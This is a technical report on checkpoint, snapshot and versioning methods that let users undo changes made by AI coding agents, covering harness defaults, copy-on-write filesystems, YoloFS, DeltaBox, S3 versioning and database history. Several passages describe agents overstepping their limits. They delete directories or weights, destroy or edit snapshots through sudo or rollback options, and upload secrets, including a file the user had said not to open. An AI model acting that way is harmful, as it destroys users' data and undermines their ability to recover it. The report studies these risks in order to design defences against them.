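Hermes Agent's first version kept a separate shadow repository for every project directory, so identical files in two projects were stored twice. Checkpoints were on by default, with an intended maximum of 50 per directory. But Nous Research acknowledges that the code meant to remove old ones did nothing, so the store could grow without limit.

According to the commit log of Hermes Agent (2026), the developers added an automatic cleanup in April 2026 but left it off by default, so that users who wanted to roll back an old session would not lose data silently. The second version reversed both defaults, so checkpoints are now off and cleanup is on.

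All projects now share one store, and these are its default limits:

| Limit | Default | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one file | 10 MB | Hermes Agent leaves the file out |
| Files in the directory | 50,000 | It takes no checkpoint |
| Checkpoints per project | 20 | It drops the oldest |
| Size of the whole store | 500 MB | It drops the oldest of each project in turn |
| Time since last use of the project | 7 days | It deletes the project's checkpoints |

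Hermes Agent drops a checkpoint quickly because it only rewrites a reference. Garbage collection then frees the space, and it runs in the background because it can take tens of seconds on a large store. Hermes Agent also tells Git to delete unreferenced objects immediately instead of after the usual two weeks. According to Git's documentation, immediate deletion raises the risk of corruption if another process is writing to the repository, and Hermes Agent guards against that by locking the store.

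Dropping a checkpoint frees only the data that no other checkpoint uses. If a project has 300 MB of files that never change, every checkpoint refers to them, so dropping 19 of 20 may free very little. Hermes Agent therefore measures the result of each drop before deciding on the next.

Hermes Agent saves one checkpoint per directory in each turn where it is about to change something, so 20 checkpoints cover the last 20 such turns. A busy user can get through that many in an afternoon, long before the seven-day limit. Because the 500 MB limit applies to all projects together, heavy work on one project can cause another's older checkpoints to be deleted, although each project keeps at least one.

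OpenDev keeps only the last 50 operations in its in-memory undo history. After a job with 200 edits, the first 150 are no longer in that history, though the shadow repository may still contain the earlier files.

### What the limits leave out

A size limit is simple to apply, but a file's size is a poor guide to whether it can be replaced. Hermes Agent's 10 MB limit is meant to keep datasets, model weights and generated media out of the store. Some of these files can be downloaded again, but others, such as the weights from three days of training or a hand-labelled dataset, may exist nowhere else.

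OpenCode, by contrast, leaves out ignored files of any size and untracked files (those the user has never added to Git) larger than 2 MiB, according to its documentation. It sets no such limit for tracked files. Here is how the default rules of both harnesses apply to four files inside the project, assuming that Hermes Agent's checkpoints are on and its own exclusion list doesn't cover the files.

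| File | Copy in the user's own Git history | Hermes Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file, 40 KB, tracked | Last committed version | Saved | Saved |
| Image, 50 MB, tracked | Last committed version | Left out | Saved |
| Survey results, 5 MB, untracked | None | Saved | Left out |
| Model weights, 4 GB, ignored | None | Left out | Left out |

OpenCode's rule saves a second copy of the image, which the user could mostly recover anyway, but skips the only copy of the survey results. It skips large untracked files because they are often logs, downloads or build output, and copying those at every step would fill the disk needlessly, but it can't distinguish them from files like the survey results.

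Ignore rules have a similar weakness. Along with build products, they exclude local settings and password files, which a build won't recreate.

Cline's *Checkpoints* explains that Cline, a coding agent that works inside an editor, commits the project to a shadow repository after every tool use, including files that the user's Git repository doesn't track. The same page warns that this can use significant storage and slow Cline down in very large repositories, and suggests turning checkpoints off if that happens. Doing so takes the user from nearly complete coverage to none, which seems worse than skipping a few large directories, if that would have been enough.

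A harness can save a file from deletion without copying it. If it intercepts a request to delete the 4 GB of weights, it could move the file to a holding folder on the same disk, much as a desktop's recycle bin does. The move takes about as long as renaming the file. The disk doesn't regain the 4 GB until the retention period ends, but saving the file takes no additional space. If a program overwrites the file in place, saving the old version still requires a copy. If the harness doesn't make one, it could at least warn the user that the file has no before-image.

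### How long to keep the copies

A before-image helps only if someone notices the damage before the tool deletes the copy. Some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed the damage only later, and it is hard to establish how much later. A missing home directory is obvious within minutes, but a wrong quantity in a stock record might go unnoticed until the next stocktaking, perhaps months away. If the tool keeps copies for seven days, a January mistake discovered at a March stocktaking can't be undone from the saved copy.

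How long it is practical to keep copies depends on how the tool stores them. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a day to the 2 GB database and the tool keeps copies for 30 days, for a total of 6,000 captures. Full copies would take 12 TB, while storing only the changed blocks would take 24 MB on top of the first copy. With block storage, extending retention from seven days to a year adds less than 300 MB, so there is little reason to keep the period short.

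A tool that has to store full copies can save space by deleting some of the older ones. If it keeps every capture for one day and one per day for the 29 days before that, it needs 229 copies, or 458 GB. A value restored from a daily copy may be almost a day older than the value the agent replaced, and the user would have to redo whatever else changed in between. For the wrong stock quantity, that is still much better than having no copy.

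Hermes Agent counts its seven-day retention period from the last time it worked on the project, so an active project's checkpoints don't expire by age. But if a user returns two weeks after the work ends and finds a broken file, the checkpoints will be gone.

Automatic cleanup can delete a saved copy because of the damage the copy was meant to repair. An earlier Hermes Agent cleanup could delete the checkpoints of any project whose directory no longer existed, but the directory might be missing because an agent deleted it. In the current version, automatic cleanup keeps these checkpoints, and manual cleanup removes them only after the user confirms. Nous Research's stated reason is that the directory may be on an external drive that isn't connected, but the precaution also helps when an agent has deleted the directory.

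### Secrets in saved copies

If a user pastes a database password into a settings file, an agent edits the file, and the user later removes the password, the copy saved before the edit still contains it. OpenCode's documentation tells users not to assume that snapshots are free of secrets, because they can hold the complete contents of tracked files and of untracked files that Git doesn't ignore.

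Undo doesn't erase the password either. In OpenCode, an undo restores the files and eventually removes messages from the active conversation, but the stored history and existing snapshots remain. Turning snapshots off stops new captures but doesn't delete old ones. To remove the password from a shadow repository, a user has to delete every reference that leads to a version containing it, then run garbage collection without the two-week delay. If 50 checkpoints contain the password, the user has to delete or rewrite all 50, along with the before-images of everything else in them.

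The risk grows if copies leave the machine. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes an investigation of Grok Build, xAI's coding harness. The harness had uploaded the whole repository with its Git history, along with an archive of the session's state that contained an unredacted file of secrets. The upload included a file that the user had told the agent not to open. A checkpoint store holds much the same material, although these uploads were not undo copies. The packs that the Cursor user found in August included archives of past agent sessions, which can contain anything an agent has read, and the user's ignore files had no effect on them.

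Leaving files of secrets out of the snapshots reduces this exposure, but then an agent that overwrites one destroys the only copy. If the store were encrypted with a key that the agent can't read, the harness could keep before-images of these files with less risk. Deleting copies early also limits exposure, but a bad write may not be discovered for months, and undoing it requires the old copy. Users can keep old copies of passwords and access keys safely if they replace those credentials as soon as they turn up in the wrong file, since a cancelled key is harmless. A customer's address or a medical record can't be cancelled, so the retention period for a store that contains such data has to account for privacy as well as undo.

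## How do copy-on-write filesystems make snapshots cheap?

A shadow repository has to read a file and write a second copy. A copy-on-write filesystem such as ZFS or Btrfs can skip that work because it writes the new version of a block to an unused part of the disk instead of overwriting the old one. A snapshot only has to prevent the filesystem from reusing the old block.

### A snapshot in a small block tree

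Copy-on-write filesystems arrange their blocks in a tree. The bottom blocks hold data, and the blocks above hold the addresses of those below, so every block can be reached from the root block at the top.

Suppose a tiny disk uses seven blocks: a root R1, two address blocks A1 and B1, and four data blocks. One of the data blocks, D2, stores a quantity of 100. The harness takes a snapshot, and then the agent changes the quantity to 50.

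```
Snapshot:  R1 → A1 → D1, D2 (quantity 100)
              → B1 → D3, D4

Live:      R2 → A2 → D1, D5 (quantity 50)
              → B1 → D3, D4
```

1. The snapshot keeps a reference to R1.
2. The filesystem writes the 50 to an unused block, D5.
3. A1 still contains the address of D2, and the snapshot needs A1 as it is. The filesystem therefore writes a new address block, A2, that leads to D1 and D5.
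4. For the same reason it writes a new root, R2, that leads to A2 and B1.
5. It records R2 as the current root.

The disk now uses ten blocks instead of the 14 it would use with a full second copy. To undo the change, the filesystem can make R1 the current root again, or a program can read the old value, 100, through R1 and write it back. If a crash happens before the last step, R1 is still the current root, so this method needs no separate journal to protect the old value.

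Without a snapshot, the filesystem would take the same steps and then free R1, A1 and D2. The btrfs Wiki explains that Btrfs can free replaced data once nothing points to it. A snapshot therefore adds little work to each write, and its main overhead is the space the old blocks still occupy.

Snapshots take up little extra space for the 2 GB database from the storage calculations. If one address block holds 200 addresses, the file's 500,000 blocks need three levels of address blocks above them. Each correction then writes four 4 KB blocks, so 200 corrections with a snapshot before each take up about 3.2 MB.

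Taking the snapshot is quick but not instant. According to Debian's *BTRFS-SUBVOLUME(8)*, Btrfs first has to flush recent writes to disk, which can take some time, and then copies only the root of the tree. *DeltaBox*, which compares ways to save an agent's state, puts snapshots in Btrfs and LVM (a Linux tool for managing disk volumes) at 10 to 100 milliseconds, and copying a directory at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

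The tree can also speed up the search for a write set. Each Btrfs block carries the number of the transaction that wrote it, which makes incremental backups easy, according to the Btrfs documentation's *Btrfs design*. Git would have to check every file for changes since the snapshot, but a program that reads these numbers can skip B1 and everything below it, because B1's number is older than the snapshot.

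### Copying the old block aside

Many filesystems, such as ext4 on Linux, overwrite data in place. Linux can still take snapshots of them with its device mapper, a layer between the filesystem and the disk. According to the kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support*, this layer saves the original data to a separate storage area before a write replaces it.

The device mapper works in chunks, which are 8 KB in the documentation's examples. When the agent changes the quantity for the first time after a snapshot, the device mapper reads the chunk that contains the 100, writes it to the snapshot's storage area, and writes the 50 over the original. This first change takes three disk operations instead of one. Later writes to the same chunk take only one, since the snapshot already has the old version.

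The device mapper gives each snapshot its own storage area and saves the old data to each one. If a harness takes 20 snapshots before a chunk changes, the first change copies the old chunk 20 times. In a block tree, all 20 roots would lead to the same old block. The device mapper therefore seems better suited to one snapshot before a risky job than to one for every tool call.

Rolling back also takes longer because the device mapper has to merge the saved chunks into the original volume. It does this in the background, and programs can use the volume in the meantime.

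The main danger is that the storage area has a fixed size. One example in the documentation gives a 1 GB volume a 100 MB area for its snapshot, and an agent can write 100 MB with one package installation. If the area fills up, the device mapper disables the snapshot and returns errors to anyone who tries to use it, so the user loses all the snapshot's before-images. The documentation advises administrators to watch the free space and expand the area in time.

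### Cloning a single file

When the file an edit will change is known in advance, a harness can clone that file instead of taking a snapshot of the whole disk. Btrfs and XFS on Linux, and APFS on Macs, support this. In Btrfs, the clone gets its own file entry but shares the original's disk blocks until a program writes to either file, according to Oracle's *Using Data Block Sharing to Copy Files*.

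On Linux, the command "cp --reflink=always stock.db before.db" makes such a clone. The clone of the 2 GB database takes almost no space, and correcting one quantity afterwards adds one 4 KB block and some addresses. The harness gets the space savings of block-level storage without tracking blocks itself.

According to Btrfs documentation's *Reflink*, a clone has to be on the same filesystem as the original, because two filesystems share no blocks. A harness that keeps its before-images on a second disk must make full copies. It may therefore have to choose between a clone that takes almost no time or space and a full copy that survives the loss of the original disk.

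The experiments in *DeltaBox* show how much block sharing can reduce the amount of data written. They overwrote 4 KB in files of up to 1 MB while keeping each file's earlier version. The amount written grew in line with file size on ext4 and on XFS without cloning, but stayed flat on XFS with cloning.

The savings were smaller when the paper replayed real edits by coding agents. For files of 128 to 256 KB, the amount written per edit fell from 320.5 KB to 174 KB, mainly because of shared blocks. It also fell for files of 1 to 8 KB, from 136 KB to 27 KB, but the paper attributes most of that to XFS writing less metadata. Most source files are small, so cloning will matter more for databases and datasets than for code.

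### Overlay filesystems

An overlay filesystem applies the same idea to whole files, so it can work on top of filesystems that can't share blocks. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes Linux's version, OverlayFS. It writes all changes to an upper directory, leaves a lower directory untouched, and presents the two to programs as one.

When a program reads stock.db, OverlayFS takes the data from the lower directory. If it opens the file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file to the upper directory, even if the program then changes nothing. If it deletes the file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper directory, which hides the original. The file in the lower directory stays unchanged and serves as the before-image, so discarding the upper directory undoes all the changes.

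Correcting a few bytes in the 2 GB database therefore requires copying all 2 GB first. Later corrections need no copying until the next snapshot.

Renaming can be just as slow. Zhong and colleagues explain that when an agent renames a file from the lower directory, OverlayFS copies the contents to the upper directory and leaves a whiteout under the old name. Brown says that when the agent renames a directory, OverlayFS by default returns the error for a move between two filesystems. The usual "mv" command then copies the whole directory. An agent that moves a 4 GB folder to "old" would cause 4 GB of writes without changing any of the contents. An optional setting avoids this for directories but not for single files.

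To take a snapshot in OverlayFS, a harness freezes the current upper directory as a layer and puts an empty one on top. After 200 snapshots there are 200 layers, and a file that the agent has never changed is at the bottom, so OverlayFS may have to check all the layers above to find it. It caches the result, but this only speeds up later lookups. According to *DeltaBox*, OverlayFS allows at most 500 layers and fixes the stack when it starts, so adding a layer means unmounting the filesystem. That isn't possible while the agent has files open on it.

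#### BranchFS

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adapts the overlay idea to agents that try several solutions in parallel. Its filesystem, BranchFS, gives each attempt a branch consisting of a directory of changed files and markers for deleted ones. The first attempt to succeed copies its changes to the parent, and BranchFS invalidates the others. The parent is read-only while the attempts run, so nobody has to merge conflicting edits.

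Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB, and abandoning 1 MB of changes took 0.9 milliseconds. None of these operations requires administrator rights, whereas Btrfs and ZFS do require them, according to Wang and Zheng.

If a project in BranchFS contains a symbolic link with an absolute path to somewhere outside the branch, an agent could change the real file through that link with no before-image. BranchFS also breaks hard links when it copies one of the linked files. It ignores requests to flush data within a branch and makes changes durable only when it commits them, so a power cut could erase the agent's recent work, though the parent's files would still be intact.

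### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to avoid OverlayFS's slow renames and growing stack of layers. It runs in the Linux kernel on top of the machine's existing filesystem. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as the root of the whole disk, so it catches the "sed -i" edit to a settings file in the home directory that Claude Code, Hermes Agent and OpenDev all miss.

YoloFS holds the agent's changes back until the user has reviewed them. Three structures make this possible:

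- The flat file store is a directory of numbered files, which contain everything the agent has changed or created.
- The override tree, which YoloFS keeps in memory, says where to find each changed path. A path can lead to a numbered file, to a location in the original filesystem, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- The journal is a file on disk to which YoloFS adds an entry for every change to the override tree. Each entry includes the path's previous target, which the paper calls a preimage. It is a pointer to the old contents and not a copy of them.

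YoloFS keeps contents separate from paths, so renames are quick because it only changes what a path points to. In the session below, the agent runs three commands, with a snapshot after each of the first two.

| Event | Override tree | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes 100 to 50 in stock.db | stock.db leads to file 1 | stock.db: file 1, previously the original |
| Snapshot | No change | Marker, generation 1 begins |
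| The agent renames "reports" to "old" | "old" leads to the original "reports", and "reports" to nothing | Rename, with both previous targets |
| Snapshot | No change | Marker, generation 2 begins |
| The agent changes 50 to 40 in stock.db | stock.db leads to file 2 | stock.db: file 2, previously file 1 |

YoloFS uses the generation number to determine when to make a new copy. File 1 dates from generation 0. When the agent opens stock.db for writing in generation 2, YoloFS creates file 2 and leaves file 1 unchanged, because a snapshot may depend on it. If the agent had made both changes within one command, YoloFS would have written the 40 directly into file 1.

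After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. To do this, it needs only the journal entries since the last marker, because they contain the previous targets. To restore the first snapshot, a program replays the journal up to that point, rebuilds the override tree with stock.db pointing to file 1, and installs the tree in the kernel. YoloFS then adds a "travel" entry to the journal and deletes nothing, so the agent can also return to the state it just left.

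The original stock.db, with its quantity of 100, stays unchanged until the user commits the changes. Only the user can commit or discard them, and the kernel rejects such requests from the agent. A commit replaces the original with the staged file, so a user who notices the mistake afterward needs another copy of the original, such as a backup.

Zhong and colleagues repeated their 11 tasks with hidden side effects, running Claude Code on YoloFS. In eight of them, the agent noticed and reversed the damage without any hint to look for it. In the "make package" task, it saw the deletions, went back to the previous snapshot, and only then read the scripts. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. For example, it noted that a deployment script had deleted the source directory and took that to be part of deployment. The user could still reject those changes. The projects were tiny,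 though, and a deleted file will be harder to spot in a list of several thousand changes.

#### Speed and the first copy

The researchers measured throughput by reading and writing an already staged 1 GB file 4 KB at a time. The percentages compare each system with plain ext4. "Cold" means the data came from the disk, and "warm" means it was already in memory.

| Operation | ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
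|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, cold | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, warm | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read, cold | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, warm | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS is about as fast as ext4 throughout. BranchFS is much slower because it runs as an ordinary program, so requests have to go from the kernel to that program and back. Wang and Zheng report better figures for BranchFS, with reads at 82% of normal speed and writes faster than normal. But they used 64 KB requests, which need a sixteenth as many trips as 4 KB requests for the same data, and the 82% applies to a mode that bypasses the program for unmodified files. Their writes were faster only because BranchFS skips the flush. Even the slower speeds would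 hardly matter for an agent that mostly edits small files and waits for a model.

The table doesn't include the first copy, since the file was already staged. Like OverlayFS, YoloFS copies a whole file from the original filesystem when an agent first opens it for writing. At the 0.5 GB/s that ext4 reached for cold reads, that copy would take at least two seconds for the 1 GB file and four for the 2 GB database.

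Snapshots can multiply the space and time this takes. Suppose the agent makes its 200 corrections to the database with 200 separate commands, and YoloFS takes a snapshot after each. Every correction then needs a new numbered file containing the whole database, and these files could total 400 GB, the same as full copies. At 0.9 GB/s, writing them would take more than seven minutes. The same 200 changes to a 40 KB source file would take up only 8 MB, so YoloFS suits programming much better than work on large databases. An underlying filesystem that shares blocks could in principle avoid most of the copying, but the researchers chose not to depend on one so that YoloFS would work with people's existing disks.

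The number of snapshots matters less than file size. Each YoloFS snapshot adds a marker to the journal, but the kernel still searches only one override tree, so lookups don't get slower. Zhong and colleagues report that YoloFS scales to hundreds of snapshots. But rolling back takes longer as the journal grows, because YoloFS has to replay more of it.

This is what each method copies when an agent makes its first 4 KB correction to the 2 GB database after a snapshot.

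| Method | Existing data copied |
|---|---|
| Btrfs or ZFS snapshot, or a cloned file | Address blocks, and at most a few data blocks |
| Device mapper | One 8 KB chunk for each snapshot |
| OverlayFS on ext4 | 2 GB |
| BranchFS | 2 GB |
| YoloFS | 2 GB |

### Saving files and memory together

Restoring files can leave a running program with data in memory that no longer matches them. If a Python process has read a quantity of 50 from a file and a harness then restores the file to 100, the process keeps using 50. *DeltaBox* presents a system that avoids this by saving the files and the agent's process together.

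For the files, it extends OverlayFS to switch layers while the agent has files open. It takes a snapshot by freezing the upper layer and adding an empty one, and goes back by selecting an earlier set of layers. The underlying filesystem is XFS with cloning, so the first write to a file duplicates only the blocks it changes. This solves the large-file problem of OverlayFS and YoloFS if the disk uses a filesystem that supports cloning.

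For memory, DeltaBox uses fork, an operating-system call that makes a second copy of a process. The two copies share their memory until one of them changes it, so this is copy-on-write again. A checkpoint goes as follows:

1. The agent's process finishes its current action and pauses.
2. It forks, and DeltaBox freezes the new copy as a template.
3. DeltaBox switches the file layers, so that files and memory match.
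4. The agent waits for the model's next reply. Meanwhile, DeltaBox writes the memory changes to disk in the background, in case it later has to drop the template.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the layers back and forks the template.

The researchers tested DeltaBox on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software projects, including Django, SymPy, several scientific libraries and some small tools. The agent used tree search, trying different fixes and often going back to an earlier state to try another. Each search had 30 rounds, with an average of 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. A step changed about 12% of the process's memory but only about 0.005% of the files, so full copies would have mostly duplicated unchanged data.

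On DeltaBox, a checkpoint took 10.8 milliseconds on average and ran entirely while the agent was waiting for the model. A restore took 1.9 milliseconds. On E2B and CubeSandbox, a checkpoint took around a second, and a restore took 425 and 644 milliseconds respectively. Saving and restoring state accounted for 39–51% of total time on those two systems and 1–2% on DeltaBox. If the model and the commands needed ten minutes, the search would take between 16 and 21 minutes on E2B and CubeSandbox and just over ten on DeltaBox.

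Some of that gap comes from scheduling rather than from copying less. The agent had to wait for checkpoints on E2B and CubeSandbox, which caused 71% and 55% of their overhead, respectively. If both systems could finish their checkpoints while the model generates its replies, as DeltaBox does, their overhead would fall to roughly 17% and 28% of total time. The remaining difference would matter for tree search, which restores an earlier state at almost every step, but a user who undoes one mistake a week would not notice a half-second delay.

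Saved memory also takes up space. With no limit on templates, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. Skipping the memory checkpoint after commands that only read, such as "cat" and "grep", can reduce this growth, and would have applied to 77% of the checkpoints. DeltaBox recognises these commands from a list, but it still switches the file layers whenever something has changed on disk, so a mistake in the list doesn't lose a before-image, as it can in Hermes Agent.

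DeltaBox's file snapshots cover only the repository the agent is working on. Restoring a snapshot leaves other files in the virtual machine unchanged.

### Fragmentation and space

A copy-on-write filesystem writes each updated block to a new location, so a file that starts out contiguous gradually fragments. According to the btrfs Wiki, this affects virtual-machine images and databases most, because programs constantly update them in place, and it happens even to files that share no data with a snapshot.

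After 200 scattered corrections, reading the 2 GB database from start to finish would take up to 400 extra jumps, one to each new block and one back. On a hard disk that needs 10 milliseconds per jump, they would add up to four seconds. The delay would be far smaller on a solid-state drive. Btrfs lets users switch copy-on-write off for a file, but according to its documentation, it can't clone such a file to one with copy-on-write on.

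Snapshots also keep deleted data. If an agent deletes 4 GB of model weights, the snapshot can restore them, but the deletion frees no disk space. An agent whose task is to free up space might see no improvement after the first deletion and go on to delete other things.

Files that programs rewrite repeatedly take up the most space in snapshots. Suppose a build replaces 500 MB of output at each of 200 steps, and the harness takes a snapshot every time. The disk then holds 100 GB of build output, of which only the last 500 MB is current. In Btrfs, this can leave less space for other work on the same disk, because all parts of the filesystem share one pool of storage. Btrfs documentation describes quotas that can limit how much space each part uses.

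Deleting old snapshots doesn't free the space immediately. According to Debian's manual, Btrfs first removes the snapshot's directory and then cleans up its data in the background, which can take a while if the snapshot shares many blocks with others. If a harness waits until the disk is full to delete snapshots, its next write may still fail.

### Rolling back other people's work

OpenZFS's *zfs-rollback.8* (2022) states that a rollback discards all data that has changed since the snapshot. Suppose the harness takes a snapshot at 10:00, the agent mistakenly changes the quantity to 50 at 10:05, and a colleague saves a report on the same filesystem at 10:20. A rollback at 10:30 removes both the mistake and the report.

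A user can keep the report by restoring only stock.db from the snapshot. But that file contains every stock record, so restoring it also undoes any sales the shop has entered since 10:00. To correct just one quantity, somebody has to look up the old value, 100, in the snapshot's copy and write it into the current database.

ZFS rollbacks can also destroy snapshots. By default, ZFS only rolls back to the most recent one. To go further, the user has to add an option that deletes every snapshot newer than the target. If a harness has taken 200 snapshots and the user rolls back to number 50, ZFS deletes the last 150, and the user can't return to them. YoloFS keeps the abandoned states for this reason.

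### Losing the snapshots

Btrfs documentation warns that "a snapshot is not a backup". The snapshot and the live files share blocks, so a bad sector or a mistaken "dd" command that writes directly to the disk can damage both. This sharing saves time and space, but it also means there may be only one physical copy of the old value. Protecting against disk failure requires a second copy on another disk, and making it the first time takes as long as any other full copy.

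An agent with enough rights can delete the snapshots too. When trying to repair its own mistake, it could destroy snapshots the user needs by running a ZFS rollback with the deletion option, which looks like a reasonable fix. A less obvious risk is that Btrfs snapshots are writable by default, so an agent that finds one while searching the disk could edit the before-image.

Wang and Zheng count the need for administrator rights as a drawback of Btrfs and ZFS because it makes them awkward for agents to use, but this requirement can be an advantage for undo. If a separate service with those rights takes read-only snapshots and the agent runs as an ordinary user, the agent can read the old versions but can't change or delete them. The snapshots lose this protection if the agent can run "sudo" without a password, as it can on many developers' machines.

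## What do object versioning and database history save, and what do they cost?

Object stores and hosted databases can keep old data further out of an agent's reach than snapshots on a laptop, which an agent that can run "sudo" can delete. The agent can't log in to the machines behind a cloud service, so the old data is harder to reach as long as the agent's access keys don't allow it to delete old versions.

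Amazon S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds whole files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Once a bucket's owner switches on versioning, S3 saves each upload as a new version with its own identifier and keeps the earlier ones. Suppose stock.csv contains a quantity of 100, and an agent uploads a version with 50 and then deletes the file.

| Request | Versions in the bucket, newest first | What an ordinary read returns |
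|---|---|---|
| A user uploads the file with 100 | v1 (100) | 100 |
| The agent uploads it with 50 | v2 (50), v1 (100) | 50 |
| The agent deletes the file | Delete marker, v2 (50), v1 (100) | "Not found" |
| The harness copies v1 forward | v3 (100), delete marker, v2 (50), v1 (100) | 100 |

A delete marker is an entry without data that hides an object's earlier versions. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains that anyone with permission can still read a hidden version by giving its identifier.

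The harness doesn't need to read the object before writing, because S3 keeps whichever version was current when the upload arrived. If a colleague had uploaded a file containing 90 a second earlier, S3 would keep that version. According to AWS, when several uploads of the same object arrive at once, S3 stores all of them. S3 returns the new version's identifier after each upload, so a harness that records it can later find the before-image as the next entry down in the object's version list.

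Skipping the read can also save money. A harness outside AWS that downloaded a 5 GB object before each of 100 overwrites would transfer 500 GB. The first 100 GB sent to the internet each month are free, and one example on AWS's S3 price page, *Amazon S3*, uses a rate of $0.09 per GB, so the downloads would cost $36.

Editing an S3 object's tags creates no new version, so the old tags are lost even with versioning on. A harness also can't switch versioning on just before a risky job, because the setting takes time to spread through S3. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after enabling it before writing or deleting anything.

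### Ways to restore an object

AWS's *Restoring previous versions* describes two ways to undo an overwrite. A program can copy the old version forward, as in the table, which preserves the whole history but stores the data a second time. Or it can permanently delete the newer version, which makes the older one current again and takes no extra space. If the object was deleted rather than overwritten, removing the delete marker brings it back.

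Copying forward is safer because a user who restores the wrong version can still return to the agent's version. But the S3 web console doesn't offer this way to restore a version in place, so its users have to delete the newer version instead. AWS's sample Python code also deletes every version newer than the target, much as a ZFS rollback destroys newer snapshots.

The choice also affects permissions. Removing a delete marker requires a deletion request with a version identifier, the same kind of request that permanently deletes data. A harness that only copies versions forward can recover a deleted file without permission to make such requests.

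### The monthly bill

Every S3 version is a complete object, and AWS charges for each one in full. A 5 GB object rewritten 100 times leaves 500 GB of old versions, even if each rewrite changed only one number. In March 2026, AWS put its storage price at slightly over 2 cents per gigabyte. The list price for standard storage in Northern Virginia was $0.023 per GB per month in September 2026, so the old versions would add

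500 × $0.023 = $11.50 per month

until somebody deletes them. The current version adds another 11.5 cents.

The bill is lower in the month of the uploads because AWS charges for the time each version has existed. *Amazon S3 FAQs* gives the example of a 4 GB object uploaded on day 1 of a 31-day month and replaced by a 5 GB version on day 16. The first version counts for the whole month and the second for 16 days, so the total is 4 + 5 × 16/31 = 6.58 GB-months, which costs about 15 cents.

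For files that agents rewrite every day, the retention period matters most. Here is what the old versions of a 5 GB object eventually add up to if agents rewrite it 100 times a day.

| Retention period | Old versions | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3,500 GB | $80.50 |
| 30 days | 15,000 GB | $345 |
| 90 days | 45,000 GB | $1,035 |

For source code the charge is negligible: 200 old versions of a 40 KB file cost about a fiftieth of a cent per month.

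Moving old versions to a storage class with a lower monthly price can cost more if they expire soon. Standard-Infrequent Access costs $0.0125 per GB per month, but AWS charges for at least 30 days, even if the object is deleted sooner. Keeping a version in standard storage for a week costs about half a cent per GB, less than half that minimum charge.

Operations that leave a file's contents unchanged can also store another full copy of it. S3 Files, a service that presents a bucket as a filesystem, turns each file operation into object versions and delete markers. According to AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files*, a permission change such as chmod writes a new version of the object, and a directory rename copies every file to its new name. If an agent renames a directory with 100 GB of files, the bucket then holds 200 GB. Renaming the directory back brings the total to 300 GB. Removing the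 delete markers from the old names instead adds no data.

### Expiry rules

An expiry rule deletes old versions after a set number of days. S3 starts counting when a newer version replaces the old one, so under a 30-day rule, a version uploaded two years ago and overwritten yesterday is kept for 30 days from the overwrite. AWS gives 7 to 90 days as the common range. It advises switching the rule off before starting recovery from an incident, so that versions don't expire during the recovery.

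A rule can also keep a set number of the most recent old versions, up to 100 according to AWS's *NoncurrentVersionExpiration*. Like OpenDev's limit of 50 operations, this cap doesn't suit agents that save often, because a long session can push out the version from before the session began.

Having no rule can cause requests to fail as well as raise the bill. AWS warns that a bucket can start to reject uploads and deletions with "service unavailable" errors if one object has millions of versions.

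### Files from before versioning, and pauses

Versioning is off by default, and in a bucket that has never had it, an overwrite destroys the old object. When the owner switches it on, existing objects stay unchanged and have the version identifier "null". Overwriting one of these objects then preserves its null version. The owner can later suspend versioning, which keeps the existing versions but changes how the bucket handles new uploads.

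| Event | Versions afterwards, newest first |
|---|---|
| A user uploads 100 before versioning is on | null (100) |
| The owner enables versioning and the agent uploads 50 | v1 (50), null (100) |
| The owner suspends versioning and a user uploads 80 | null (80), v1 (50) |
| A user deletes the file | Delete marker, v1 (50) |

The third step destroys the original value. According to AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets*, every upload during a suspension gets the null identifier and overwrites any existing null version, however old. The deletion in the last step permanently removes the 80, leaving only the agent's mistaken 50. Someone who suspends versioning for a few days to save money can therefore lose before-images that had been safe for years.

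### Google Cloud Storage and Azure

Google Cloud Storage identifies each version of an object by a "generation" number. With versioning on, deleting an object turns its current version into an old one and adds no delete marker. Restoring the object means copying that old version to create a new current one.

Google also offers soft delete, which works without versioning. It keeps deleted and overwritten objects for a set period, seven days by default, and nobody can permanently remove them before it ends. This helps protect against an agent with broad rights, but one that can change the bucket's settings could turn soft delete off before deleting anything. Google charges for storing the retained objects, so a file that programs rewrite constantly can be expensive here too.

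Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage also has versioning and soft delete, with a soft-delete period of up to 365 days. Its charges differ from Amazon's because Azure divides large files into blocks and, by default, charges only once for a block that several versions share. If a program changes one 4 MB block of a 5 GB file 100 times and uploads only that block each time, the old versions add about 400 MB instead of 500 GB. But most simple tools upload the whole file again, and Azure then counts all the blocks as new.

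### History inside a database

If an object store holds a database as one file, restoring a single value means downloading the old version of the file and copying the value into the current one, much as with a filesystem snapshot. A database that keeps its own history can make this much easier.

#### System-versioned tables

Microsoft's SQL Server and the open-source MariaDB support system-versioned tables, which have been part of the SQL standard since 2011. The database records when each version of a row was valid. If the agent changes the quantity from 100 to 50 at 10:05, SQL Server copies the old row into a history table and marks it as valid until 10:05. This query returns the before-image:

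```
SELECT quantity FROM stock
FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF '2026-12-01 10:04'
WHERE id = 15;
```

The user can write the 100 back without changing any other row. The history also has the exact value the agent replaced, because the database saves it in the same transaction as the change.

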